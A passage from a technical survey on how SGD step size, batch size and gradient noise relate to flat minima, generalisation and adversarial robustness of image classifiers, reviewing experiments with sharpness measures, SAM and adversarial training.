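| Step size η | Sharpness, MNIST | Test accuracy, MNIST | Sharpness, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 73,102 | 96.8% | 1,176,416 | 71.7% |
| 0.01 | 7,629 | 98.1% | 386,314 | 80.7% |
| 0.05 | 168 | 98.5% | 148,640 | 74.8% |
| 0.1 | 3,668 | 97.7% | 95,287 | 60.9% |

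On MNIST, sharpness falls more than 400-fold as the step size η increases to 0.05, then rises. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the SDE approximation fails at the largest step size. On CIFAR-10, sharpness falls throughout, but the flattest result has the worst accuracy, and they attribute that low accuracy to unstable training. At η = 0.01 on MNIST, sharpness averaged 12,285 across three seeds, so small differences in the table mean little.

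Another possible cause of the larger differences is that the runs with small steps were less fully trained. With the number of epochs fixed, the total training time in the sense of gradient flow (η times the number of steps) is proportional to η/B, so a run with 50 times the ratio has trained for 50 times as long. With cross-entropy loss, curvature tends to fall late in training as the fit improves. In one MNIST run with B = 32, the measure dropped from 15,232 after 5 epochs to 190 after 20.

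The results also don't show that the Fisher correction adds much, because in the SGD runs on MNIST the new measure is close to 500 times the ordinary trace at all three batch sizes. The theory doesn't single out the correction either. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that in their approximation the probability of ending in a basin depends only on H, and that G enters through an algebraic rewriting. As printed, their bound on the gap between training and test loss shrinks as sharpness grows, which contradicts the accompanying text.

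### Training without gradient noise

Large batches also mean fewer updates. On CIFAR-10, an epoch has about 195 updates with B = 256 but only 10 with B = 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) argues that this shortage of updates causes the drop in test accuracy, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that adjusting the number of updates can eliminate the drop. Keskar and colleagues trained until the loss stopped improving, but their large-batch runs may still have made fewer updates.

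In 2021 Jonas Geiping and colleagues removed gradient noise by training networks on CIFAR-10 with the full batch at every step. They matched SGD's test accuracy by adding explicit regularisation, including a penalty on gradient norms like the one in the modified loss. Gradient noise is therefore not necessary for good test accuracy. The result fits the view that noise helps by acting as such a penalty, but it doesn't settle whether noise leads to flatter minima.

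### When noise leads to sharper minima

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, answer that question exactly for deep linear networks. The targets are a linear function of the input plus random errors that the network cannot fit. All global minima compute the same function, but their sharpness, measured by the trace of the Hessian, has no upper limit. Instead of following SGD's path, Xu and colleagues find the global minima with the smallest average squared batch gradient. The modified loss selects these minima in the limit of small steps. They all have the same sharpness, which splits into two parts:

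sharpness = T_min + Δ_SGD.

T_min is the lowest sharpness at which the network can represent the target function, so every algorithm that reaches a global minimum must accept it. Δ_SGD is what SGD adds, and it is never negative. Whether it is zero depends on how the label noise is spread over the network's outputs:

- If all outputs have equally strong and uncorrelated label noise, Δ_SGD is zero and SGD favours the flattest minimum.
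- If the noise is unequal, SGD favours a sharper minimum, and the excess can be arbitrarily large.
- If there is no label noise, or if every step uses the full batch, gradients do not fluctuate at any global minimum, so the penalty favours neither flat nor sharp ones.

The reason is that the gradient fluctuations count each output's contribution to the curvature in proportion to its noise, whereas the trace counts all outputs equally. Consider a two-layer network that copies two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs, with label noise of standard deviation 1 on the first output and σ on the second. The formula of Xu and colleagues gives:

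| σ | T_min | Δ_SGD | Total sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| 100 | 8 | 137.7 | 145.7 |

At σ = 10, the weight from the first input into the hidden layer shrinks from 1 to 0.38, which reduces the fluctuations that the noisy output causes in the second layer. To keep the function unchanged, the weight from the hidden layer to the quiet output must grow to 2.67. This larger weight adds little gradient noise because the quiet output's labels are accurate, but it adds a lot of curvature.

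The result is compatible with the label-noise theorem because that theorem covers networks with a single output, where noise cannot be unequal across outputs. The result also explains why runs can appear to contradict each other. The final sharpness in this model does not depend on the starting weights, so SGD sharpens from a flat start and flattens from a sharp one.

Xu and colleagues also found the predicted increase in sharpness with unequal label noise in non-linear networks, including transformers, on regression and classification tasks. In a linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch training stopped the increase, which suggests that gradient noise caused it. However, their theory includes only the leading effect of small steps and does not cover the edge of stability. They leave open whether large steps would suppress the sharpening.

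## Does a flat minimum make a model less sensitive to its inputs?

A flat minimum limits how much small input changes affect a network's output, but only near the training examples, and only if the network fits them exactly and has small first-layer weights. Ma and Ying proved this link and used the stability condition to relate it to the step size and batch size. Their bounds are too loose to guarantee robustness in practice. A network at a sharp minimum can be just as insensitive to its inputs, so low sensitivity does not imply flatness. In experiments, a training method designed to find flat minima made networks somewhat harder to attack, but far less so than adversarial training did.

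### How a weight change can imitate an input change

In this section, f(x) is the network's output, a single number, not the training loss. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁, and the later layers turn W₁x into the output. Adding δ to the input changes W₁x by W₁δ, and so does adding W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖² to W₁. So if small changes to the weights barely change the output, small changes to the input barely change it either.

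To make this precise, let g be the gradient of the output with respect to W₁x. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂W₁ = g xᵀ and ∂f/∂x = W₁ᵀ g.

The weight gradient has length ‖g‖‖x‖. The input gradient has length at most ‖W₁‖‖g‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which W₁ can stretch a vector. Hence

‖∂f/∂x‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖) · ‖∂f/∂W₁‖.

Flatness enters through the squared loss ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² on each example. Write ∇f for the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. The Hessian of the example's loss is ∇f∇fᵀ + (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇²f, and at an exact fit the second part is zero. The trace of the training loss's Hessian H is then the average of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖². Since ∂f/∂W₁ is part of ∇f, Ma and Ying conclude that

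average of ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / min ‖xᵢ‖²) · tr H.

If the targets are +1 and −1, a model that fits the training data exactly has a score of +1 or −1 on every training example. To first order, the distance from an example to the decision boundary is then 1 divided by the length of its input gradient, so a smaller gradient means a more distant boundary. For example, if ‖W₁‖ equals the norm of every input and the trace is 4, the root-mean-square length of the input gradient is at most 2. An example whose gradient has length 2 lies about 0.5 from the boundary.

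### How the step size and batch size enter

Ma and Ying call a minimum stable to order k if the k-th moments of the weights' displacement meet their earlier stability requirement. For k = 1, the moment is the average displacement, which follows full-batch gradient descent at any batch size B. The sharpness can therefore be at most 2/η. No diagonal entry of the Hessian exceeds the sharpness, so a model with w weights has a Hessian trace of at most 2w/η and a root-mean-square weight gradient of at most √(2w/η).

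For general k, they prove that

average of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂ₖ ≤ (w/B)^(1/(2k)) · √(2B/η),

where the 2k-norm is the 2k-th root of the sum of the entries' 2k-th powers. The batch size cancels at k = 1. At k = 2 the bound grows as B^(1/4), so a batch 16 times as large doubles it. With a million weights and η = 0.1, the bounds are as follows, before the factor for first-layer weights and input size.

| Batch size | k = 1 | k = 2 | From tr H ≤ 2B/η |
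|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,472 | 283 | 18 |
| 256 | 4,472 | 566 | 72 |

The smaller numbers at k = 2 do not necessarily mean the gradients are smaller, because the 4-norm of a vector with a million entries can be up to 32 times smaller than its ordinary length.

The last column comes from a short calculation that starts from the same definition of stability but does not bound each weight separately. Suppose the displacement starts with variance 1 in every weight, so that its expected squared length is w. One SGD step changes this to w − 2η tr H + η² E[tr(H_B²)], where H_B is the batch's Hessian. Stability of order 2 implies that the result is at most w, so E[tr(H_B²)] ≤ (2/η) tr H. At an exact fit, H_B is the average of the matrices ∇f∇fᵀ in the batch, and this makes E[tr(H_B²)] at least (tr H)²/B. Therefore

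tr H ≤ 2B/η.

This bound does not depend on the number of weights. The largest trace it allows shrinks with larger steps and smaller batches, following the same ratio of step size to batch size that governs the noise floor. It is only an upper limit, and a typical run can settle at a minimum where the average over runs is unstable, as explained in the section on large step sizes.

To reach a statement about robustness, Ma and Ying need a bound at every training example, not just on average, and at nearby inputs as well. They assume that the weight gradient does not grow much when the weights move slightly, with a constant C limiting the growth. For a small enough input change of ℓ2 length δ, the output then changes by at most

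C√d · (‖W₁ᵀ‖₂ₖ / min ‖xᵢ‖₂ₖ) · [(2Nw/B)^(1/(2k)) · √(2B/η) + 1] · δ,

where d is the number of input values and N the number of training examples. Take images of 784 pixels, N = 5,000, B = 16, k = 2, and the same w and η as before, and set C and the ratio of norms to 1. The bound is then about 79,000δ. Moving an output from 1 to 0 takes a change of 1, which the theorem excludes only for perturbations shorter than 0.000013. Yet the smallest possible change to one pixel of an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. For such images, the theorem guarantees nothing.

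These bounds are also too loose to show which of two trained networks is less sensitive to its inputs. A network trained with B = 256 could have smaller input gradients than one trained with B = 16, and both would satisfy their bounds. The theorems establish that flatness and input sensitivity are connected and identify the settings that tighten the bound, but the strength of the connection in practice has to be measured.

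### Which networks the theorem covers

The argument requires squared loss, a single output and an exact fit, whereas most image classifiers have many outputs and use cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero. It also requires every entry of W₁ to be a separate weight. Ma and Ying include convolutional networks among the models covered, but these apply the same filter at many positions, and the contributions from different positions to the filter's gradient can cancel.

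The inequality can fail when inputs share a weight, as they do in a convolutional network. Let a single filter weight a multiply both inputs, and let the output be f = b₁ax₁ + b₂ax₂, with a = b₁ = 1, b₂ = −1 and x = (1, 1). The derivative of f is 0 with respect to a and 1 with respect to each of b₁ and b₂, so the squared length of ∇f is 2. With ‖W₁‖ = 1 and ‖x‖² = 2, the inequality would limit the squared input gradient to 1, but it is 2. A version for convolutional networks would need an additional argument.

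### Rescaling the layers

The rescaling objection of Laurent Dinh and colleagues also counts against any claim that robustness requires flatness. In a ReLU network, the rescaling multiplies one layer's weights by a positive constant and divides the next layer's weights by the same constant. In the two-weight network with output abx, it moves the weights along the curve ab = 1. Every point on that curve fits the data perfectly if all inputs are 1 or −1 and each target equals its input.

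| Weights (a, b) | Trace of the Hessian | True squared input gradient | Ma and Ying's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0.1, 10) | 100.01 | 1 | 1.0001 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 1 | 10,001 |

The bound holds in every row, but the trace alone does not determine how tight it is. The bound is nearly exact at one sharp minimum and 10,000 times too large at the other.

Ma and Ying reply that SGD does not reach such lopsided solutions in practice. In a ReLU network, gradient flow leaves the difference between successive layers' squared weights unchanged, so the first layer cannot grow large unless the other layers grow too. Larger steps also reduce the imbalance in the two-weight network, as an earlier section showed. Ma and Ying tracked ‖W₁‖ in a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. It rose from 1.03 at the start to 2.01 after 10,000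 steps and 2.27 after 50,000, when it had almost stopped growing. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary starting weights, but the conclusion then depends on the training path as well as on flatness.

Large first-layer weights can also make a model at a flat minimum sensitive to its inputs. Suppose a model's output is b(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), and its training inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with targets 1 and −1. The weights b = 1, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 100 fit both examples, and the trace is 2, the lowest value any perfect fit can have. But the input gradient is (1, 100), so moving x₂ by 0.01 can bring the output to zero. Because x₂ is always zero in training, the gradient for u₂ is zero, and SGD leaves that weight where it started. Something similar can happen with the corner pixels of MNIST digits, which are black in nearly every image. Small starting weights or weight decay would reduce this sensitivity,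 but choosing a flatter minimum would not.

In a model with only one layer, flatness does not explain differences in sensitivity to inputs. The earlier linear model with a single training example has the same Hessian at every perfect fit, so all these fits are equally flat, and the bound reduces to the squared input gradient being at most ‖w‖². The weights (4, 2) and (0, 10) differ in robustness only because their norms differ.

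### Measured input gradients

Ma and Ying compared the root-mean-square input gradient and weight gradient at the end of training. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 500 ReLU neurons on 1,000 images from each of five Fashion-MNIST classes, and a small convolutional network on 1,000 images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes. They varied the step size with the batch size fixed at 20, and the batch size with the step size fixed at 0.1. They ran SGD for 100,000 steps and repeated each setting five times.

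In their scatter plots, the two gradients rise and fall together, and larger steps and smaller batches tend to lower both. They describe the correlations as strong but report no coefficients. Results were similar for a residual network trained on ten classes of CIFAR-100 and, in most cases, for the 4-norm and 6-norm versions of the gradients. Some correlation is expected because both gradients contain the factor g. The experiments cover only training inputs and include no attacks, so they test the link between flatness and input gradients but not the link to robust accuracy.

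Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, measured input gradients in a full ten-class network. Their measure, geometric complexity, sums the squared input gradients of all the logits (the class scores before they become probabilities) and averages that sum over the training set. For a linear model, it equals the sum of the squared weights, which is 20 for the weights (4, 2) and 100 for (0, 10).

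They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD, without momentum, data augmentation or a step-size schedule. All runs reached zero training loss. Larger step sizes and smaller batches each gave lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy. They report very similar results with momentum and with Adam. Penalising the squared norm of the batch gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions, also lowered geometric complexity. So did training on partly random labels, as expected if label noise leads to flatter minima and flatter minima have smaller input gradients.

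Dherin and colleagues explain the effect with the modified loss from the last section, in which finite steps act as a penalty on batch gradients. For cross-entropy loss, this penalty contains the squared weight gradient of each logit, multiplied by the squared error in the corresponding class probability. It also contains products of gradients from different examples and classes. If these products are small or positive, the penalty favours small weight gradients until the model fits the training data perfectly.

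To get from weight gradients to input gradients, they extend the first-layer inequality to all layers. Let hᵢ be the input to layer i. For a single output, their theorem is

‖∂f/∂x‖² ≤ ‖∇f‖² / (T₁² + … + T_l²), with Tᵢ = √(1 + ‖hᵢ‖²) / (‖Wᵢ‖ · ‖∂hᵢ/∂x‖),

where l is the number of layers. The term for the first layer alone is essentially the inequality of Ma and Ying, since h₁ = x. Adding the other layers makes the bound much less vulnerable to rescaling. Each layer's share of ‖∇f‖², divided by its own Tᵢ², is itself a bound on the squared input gradient, and rescaling does not change it. The combined bound always lies between the smallest and largest of these single-layer bounds. In the two-weight network it equals the true value of 1 in all three rows of the table above.

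Low geometric complexity does not guarantee robustness, because cross-entropy loss does not hold the scores to specific values as an exact squared-loss fit does. For example, halving all the weights of the last layer cuts geometric complexity to a quarter without moving the decision boundary.

### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches directly for flat minima. At each step it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Adversarial training is similar but perturbs the inputs instead of the weights.

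In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) trained an 18-layer residual network separately with standard SGD, SAM and adversarial training. All three used momentum, weight decay and the same step-size schedule. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step PGD attack, averaged over three runs, were as follows.

| Training | Clean images | ℓ∞, ε = 1/255 | ℓ∞, ε = 2/255 | ℓ2, ε = 32/255 |
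|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SGD | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% | 51.7% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6% | 45.1% | 9.4% | 56.3% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, ε = 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% | 84.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 84.2% | 81.5% | 78.4% | 80.8% |

SAM improved robustness at every perturbation size, and larger ρ improved it more. On CIFAR-100, ρ = 0.4 raised accuracy at ε = 1/255 from 13.6% to 28.3% and clean accuracy from 76.9% to 78.7%. But these perturbations are very small. Researchers usually test CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, where the best SAM network's accuracy can be no higher than the 15.6% it achieved at 2/255.

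Wei and colleagues recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy must not fall. SAM roughly doubles the computation needed for training, while ten-step adversarial training increases it about tenfold. The accuracy argument is weak for CIFAR-10, where the mildest adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points and gave far more robustness than SAM. It is stronger for CIFAR-100, where the same training lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) also reports that SAM alone gives better robustness than optimisers such as Adam.

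It is less clear that flatness causes the improvement. Wei and colleagues did not measure how flat their networks were, and they did not use an attack such as AutoAttack that would guard against gradient masking. They suggest instead that SAM shifts weight from fragile input features to robust ones, and they analyse a linear classifier to support this. One feature equals the correct label, +1 or −1, with probability p, and small perturbations cannot change its sign. The other d features each have variance 1 and a small mean m in the direction of the label, so an attacker can easily cancel their signal. With the weights on these weak features fixed at 1, the most accurate weight for the robust feature is

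ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2m).

Adversarial training with ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε < m multiplies this weight by m/(m − ε). SAM with a weight perturbation of size ε also increases it. The paper gives the increase as a factor of approximately 1 + 2ε²/3, but its proof omits a factor of 1/(2d) from an exponent. Correcting this gives about 1 + ε²/(3d). If p = 0.95, m = 0.2, d = 100 and ε = 0.1, adversarial training doubles the weight from 7.4 to 14.7, while SAM raises it by about 0.003%. The model therefore predicts the direction of SAM's effect but does not explain the size of the gains in the experiments.

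SAM can even favour weaker features. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) proves that for a linear model with logistic loss, SAM's continuous-time version approaches the same direction as gradient descent, the one with the largest ℓ2 margin, so SAM gives no lasting gain in robustness there. The result can differ in a diagonal two-layer network, which gives each input coordinate its own product of two weights. Take the single training example (1, 2) and a version of SAM that perturbs every weight by ρ = 1. If the weights for the first coordinate start at 1.5 and those for the second at 0.5, their theorem implies that the first product grows and the second goes to zero. The classifier then relies on the first coordinate alone, and the example lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the boundary. Gradient descent ends up relying on the second coordinate, which puts the example at a distance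 of 2.

In 2021, David Stutz and colleagues directly compared flatness with robustness in adversarially trained networks. They measured how much the loss on adversarial examples rises when the weights change, and scaled the changes to each layer's weights so that rescaling a layer would not affect the result. Networks with a flatter adversarial loss tended to have higher robust accuracy on test images. Natural training minimises the ordinary loss instead, and a network can be at a flat minimum of that loss while its loss on adversarial examples is high and steep.

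### When flatness only reflects confidence

With cross-entropy loss, a classifier can look flat just because it is confident. For logistic regression on an input x, the trace of the Hessian is p(1 − p)‖x‖², where p is now the predicted probability of one class. The trace does not depend on the correct label. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the decision boundary and 0.007 at a score of either 5 or −5.

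In 2024 Nils Philipp Walter and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks. They measured flatness around an input as an iterative attack perturbed it. The loss surface became sharper until the prediction flipped. As the attack continued, it reached a flat region where the prediction stayed wrong, which they called an "uncanny valley". Flatness around an input therefore does not show that the prediction is correct or that the boundary is far from the original image. They conclude that a robustness guarantee also needs a limit on how quickly the function changes around its examples.

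The link between confidence and curvature also complicates comparisons between trained networks. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) compared 240 minima of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They combined six regularisation settings with ten random seeds, two batch sizes and two step sizes, and kept the starting weights and data order the same across the regularisation settings. They measured sharpness mainly with the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, which do not change when layers are rescaled.

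They tested robustness with common corruptions such as noise, JPEG compression and changes in contrast. These corruptions do not target the model's weaknesses, so the results measure average-case rather than adversarial robustness. With B = 256 and η = 0.001, they obtained the following averages. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies they reported.

| Training | Fisher–Rao norm | Clean test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Drop, in points | Training accuracy |
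|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.03 | 72.0% | 58.6% | 13.4 | 100% |
| Weight decay | 0.07 | 72.1% | 58.6% | 13.5 | 100% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.05 | 0.11 | 79.4% | 66.3% | 13.1 | 100% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.25 | 8.7 | 83.5% | 68.5% | 15.0 | 93% |
| Data augmentation | 3.9 | 88.6% | 68.8% | 19.8 | 99% |
| Augmentation and SAM | 5.6 | 90.8% | 71.4% | 19.4 | 98% |

A larger Fisher–Rao norm means a sharper minimum, so the networks that performed best on corrupted images had much sharper minima than the unregularised networks. Even training with SAM led to sharper minima in most settings. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness partly reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned and need not be a fault.

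The table does not suggest that sharpness itself makes a network more robust. Weight decay doubled the Fisher–Rao norm without improving accuracy on corrupted images. SAM with ρ = 0.0025 gave a flatter network than no regularisation and still raised that accuracy to 60.1%. SAM with ρ = 0.5 gave the largest Fisher–Rao norm, 14.8, and the lowest accuracy on corrupted images, 52.8%. Most of the gain from augmentation comes from better accuracy on clean images, and corruption lowers accuracy by more points in the augmented networks than in the unregularised one.

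Differences in fit may explain part of the rise in sharpness. The four networks with the largest norms did not fit the training set perfectly, and cross-entropy curvature is higher for examples that a network classifies with low confidence. Ma and Ying's theorem also does not apply to these networks, because it requires an exact fit.

In a simpler experiment in the same paper, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles and gradually brought the circles closer together. All the networks classified every training and test point correctly, but both measures of sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. When the gap is 10% of the outer circle's radius, any boundary that separates the two classes must pass within half that distance of some points. The sharper networks are therefore easier to attack, but so is any other accurate classifier of such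 closely spaced data, however flat its minimum.

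## Do small batches and large step sizes produce models that are harder to attack?

Image classifiers trained with small batches usually resist simple attacks better than those trained with large batches at the same step size. In one small network, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 4% as the batch size rose from 16 to 2,048, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. In other experiments, raising the step size along with the batch size largely prevented such losses. However, all these experiments used weak attacks and did not separate the effect of gradient noise from that of longer training. More recent studies find that large steps make networks rely less on misleading features, but a network can become easier to attack even as it relies less on those features.

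### One network at eight batch sizes

In the CIFAR-10 comparison from the first section, Yao and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. They trained it at each batch size, without weight decay or dropout, until the training loss was 0.001 or lower, and then attacked it with FGSM at two perturbation sizes. Sharpness below refers to the training loss, and the last column gives the norm of the gradient of the test loss with respect to the input.

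| Batch size | Clean test accuracy | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | Sharpness | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.7% | 42.7% | 30.4% | 0.64 | 20.4 |
| 32 | 76.8% | 43.3% | 31.2% | 0.97 | 23.6 |
| 64 | 77.3% | 44.8% | 32.6% | 0.77 | 21.5 |
| 128 | 78.8% | 39.1% | 25.2% | 1.33 | 14.0 |
| 256 | 78.5% | 34.9% | 20.0% | 3.34 | 14.1 |
| 512 | 79.3% | 25.1% | 12.9% | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| 1,024 | 78.5% | 21.6% | 8.4% | 51.7 | 13.3 |
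| 2,048 | 77.3% | 16.3% | 3.8% | 80.2 | 18.1 |

Robust accuracy rises slightly up to B = 64 and then falls with every doubling of the batch size. Sharpness stays below 1 up to B = 64 and then climbs to 125 times its value at B = 16.

The same gap appears on the training images, so poor generalisation cannot explain it. All eight networks classify every training image correctly, but FGSM at ε = 0.02 reduces that accuracy to 48% at B = 16 and 4% at B = 2,048. The large-batch network's decision boundaries lie close even to the images it has fitted.

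Yao and colleagues found the same trend in two other networks. In one with four convolutional layers, accuracy at ε = 0.02 fell from 38% at B = 256 to 16% at B = 2,048, while clean accuracy stayed near 79%. In a residual network on CIFAR-100, accuracy at the same ε fell from 34.5% at B = 64 to 28.4% at B = 256. Sharpness rose about 50-fold in the residual network but only sevenfold in the other network, where robustness fell much further, so sharpness is a poor guide to how much robustness a network loses.

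### Why the measured input gradients do not explain the fall

Large-batch networks do not have larger input gradients, so a simple increase in sensitivity to the input does not explain their lower robustness. The gradient norm on test images is 20.4 at B = 16 and 18.1 at B = 2,048. It is lowest at B = 512, where robust accuracy is already less than half of its value at B = 16. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the input, a measure of how sharply the loss curves as the image changes, is also lowest at B = 512. Yao and colleagues conclude that neither quantity tracks robustness, and suggest that large-batch networks have less stable decision boundaries.

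The gradient of the loss is a poor measure of the distance to the boundary, though. To first order, that distance is the score divided by the norm of the score's gradient. With the logistic loss, the loss gradient is the score gradient divided by 1 + e^score, so it shrinks rapidly as the network becomes more confident. Suppose two networks classify an image correctly:

- The first gives it a score of 5, with a score gradient of length 5. The boundary is at a distance of 1, and the loss gradient has length 0.033.
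- The second gives it a score of 10, with a score gradient of length 20. The boundary is only 0.5 away, but the loss gradient has length 0.0009.

The second network is easier to attack although its loss gradient is about 37 times smaller.

Averaging over the test set is also a problem because misclassified images probably account for most of the average, and an attacker has no need to perturb those. At B = 16 the input gradient norm is 20.4 on test images but only 0.05 on training images, all of which the network classifies correctly. The measurements therefore rule out the average loss gradient as an explanation, but not first-order sensitivity in general. Testing first-order sensitivity would require measuring the score gap and its gradient for each correctly classified image.

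### Raising the step size with the batch size

A larger batch at the same step size η also means a lower ratio η/B, which the theory of gradient noise identifies as the quantity that matters. Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, tested whether keeping this ratio constant would preserve robustness. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, in three ways:

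1. They kept η at 0.01 for 100 epochs while varying the batch size.
2. They kept η/B at 0.00015625 for 100 epochs, so that η rose in proportion to the batch size.
3. They copied the settings of Yao and colleagues, which they describe as a step size of 0.01 halved every five epochs, with momentum of 0.9.

They attacked the networks with FGSM and PGD, using ε = 0.3 on the two greyscale datasets and ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-10. With the copied settings, they reproduced the earlier trend but got different accuracies. With η fixed, robust accuracy again generally fell as the batch size grew. With η/B fixed, clean accuracy, robust accuracy and sharpness stayed roughly constant across batch sizes.

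Large batches therefore don't necessarily make a network more vulnerable to attack. In the runs that reproduced the earlier trend, accuracy on clean images also fell as batch size increased, so part of the drop in accuracy under attack may come from images that the network already misclassified without an attack.

Kamath and colleagues also found an exception to the usual trend. They trained a network with four small convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST at a fixed step size. As the batch size grew, both its sharpness and its accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks increased, so sharpness alone cannot determine robustness. This network also used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training and adds noise that does not depend on the batch size. The dropout or the network's smaller size might explain the reversal, but the experiment does not test either explanation.

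### Gradient noise or longer training?

Keeping η/B constant for a fixed number of epochs also keeps the sum of all the step sizes constant, and this sum is the training time in the sense of gradient flow. The next table gives the sum at four example batch sizes for Kamath and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, which used 40,000 training images.

| Batch size | Updates in 100 epochs | Sum of step sizes, η = 0.01 | Step size at fixed η/B | Sum of step sizes, fixed η/B |
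|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 250,000 | 2,500 | 0.0025 | 625 |
| 64 | 62,500 | 625 | 0.01 | 625 |
| 256 | 15,625 | 156 | 0.04 | 625 |
| 1,024 | 3,906 | 39 | 0.16 | 625 |

At a fixed step size, the run with B = 1,024 has 64 times less training and 64 times less noise, as measured by η/B, than the run with B = 16. Holding η/B constant removes both differences, so the experiment shows that at least one of them matters, but not whether it is the training, the noise or both.

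Longer training could plausibly improve robustness by itself. When a linear classifier is trained with logistic loss, gradient descent keeps changing the direction of the weight vector after fitting all the examples, and that direction slowly approaches the one with the largest ℓ2 margin. A run that stops early can classify every example correctly while some are still close to the boundary. Longer training also tends to lower sharpness under cross-entropy loss, so it could produce both flatness and robustness without either causing the other.

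Momentum adds a fading sum of earlier updates to each step. If the gradient is steady, a coefficient of 0.9 eventually makes each step ten times as large, much as a tenfold increase in step size would. When Kamath and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0 to 0.9 at a fixed step size η, sharpness fell and robustness usually improved. At a fixed ratio of step size to batch size, η/B, momentum made no significant difference. If robustness kept rising with the noise level, the extra momentum should have helped there too. A simpler explanation is that the networks with a fixed ratio had already trained long enough to gain most of the benefit, though a noise effect that levels off would produce the same result.

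Yao and colleagues controlled for training length better by requiring every network to reach a loss of 0.001 or less, but the small-batch networks may have gone well below that limit. A cleaner test would train the large-batch networks at the same small step size for many more epochs. At B = 1,024 and η = 0.01, reaching a step-size sum of 625 would take 1,600 epochs. If the network were still fragile after that, longer training alone could not explain the difference.

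Batch normalisation is another possible cause. It rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch, so each image's output during training depends on the other images in the batch. This randomness weakens as the batch grows, whatever the step size. The network in the eight-row table uses batch normalisation, so changing the batch size changed this randomness as well as the gradient noise. Since robust accuracy stayed steady at a fixed η/B, batch normalisation is probably not the main cause.

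### How much would stronger attacks change?

All these experiments predate AutoAttack, and there are signs that they overestimate robustness. Yao and colleagues state that a ten-step version of FGSM gave the same results as the single step, but their results for other networks contradict this. For a third CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 15.3% after the single-step attack and 4.5% after the ten-step attack. On MNIST, it was 60.4% after one step and 77.3% after ten. A multi-step attack with the same perturbation limit should reduce accuracy at least as much as a single step, so their ten-step attack was probably badly tuned for MNIST.

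Wei and colleagues' ordinary SGD network, described in the previous section, is much larger than the small-batch network and kept only 8.9% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at ε = 2/255. The small-batch network keeps 30% at ε = 0.02, which is more than twice as large a perturbation (about 5/255) if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a well-tuned attack would probably lower that accuracy a great deal.

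A stronger attack could also change the ranking. If small-batch networks have trained for longer and are more confident, gradient masking alone may make FGSM and PGD fail on them more often. The PGD results of Kamath and colleagues make it less likely that the ranking is an artefact of single-step attacks, but guarding against masking would require an attack such as AutoAttack. At ε = 0.02, AutoAttack might bring all the networks close to zero accuracy, and comparing them would then require smaller perturbations.

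Adversarial training has a much larger effect on robustness than batch size does. Yao and colleagues trained their third CIFAR-10 network for ten more epochs on adversarial examples. Its accuracy under the ten-step attack rose from 4.5% to 63.4% with single-step FGSM examples and to 63.9% with ten-step examples. Clean accuracy fell from 79.5% to about 71% or 72%.

### Large steps and misleading features

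Newer work on step size mostly concerns spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, if most training photographs of cows show grass, a network can learn to recognise grass and then misclassify a cow on a beach. The grass is a misleading feature, or shortcut, and the cow's shape is the core feature.

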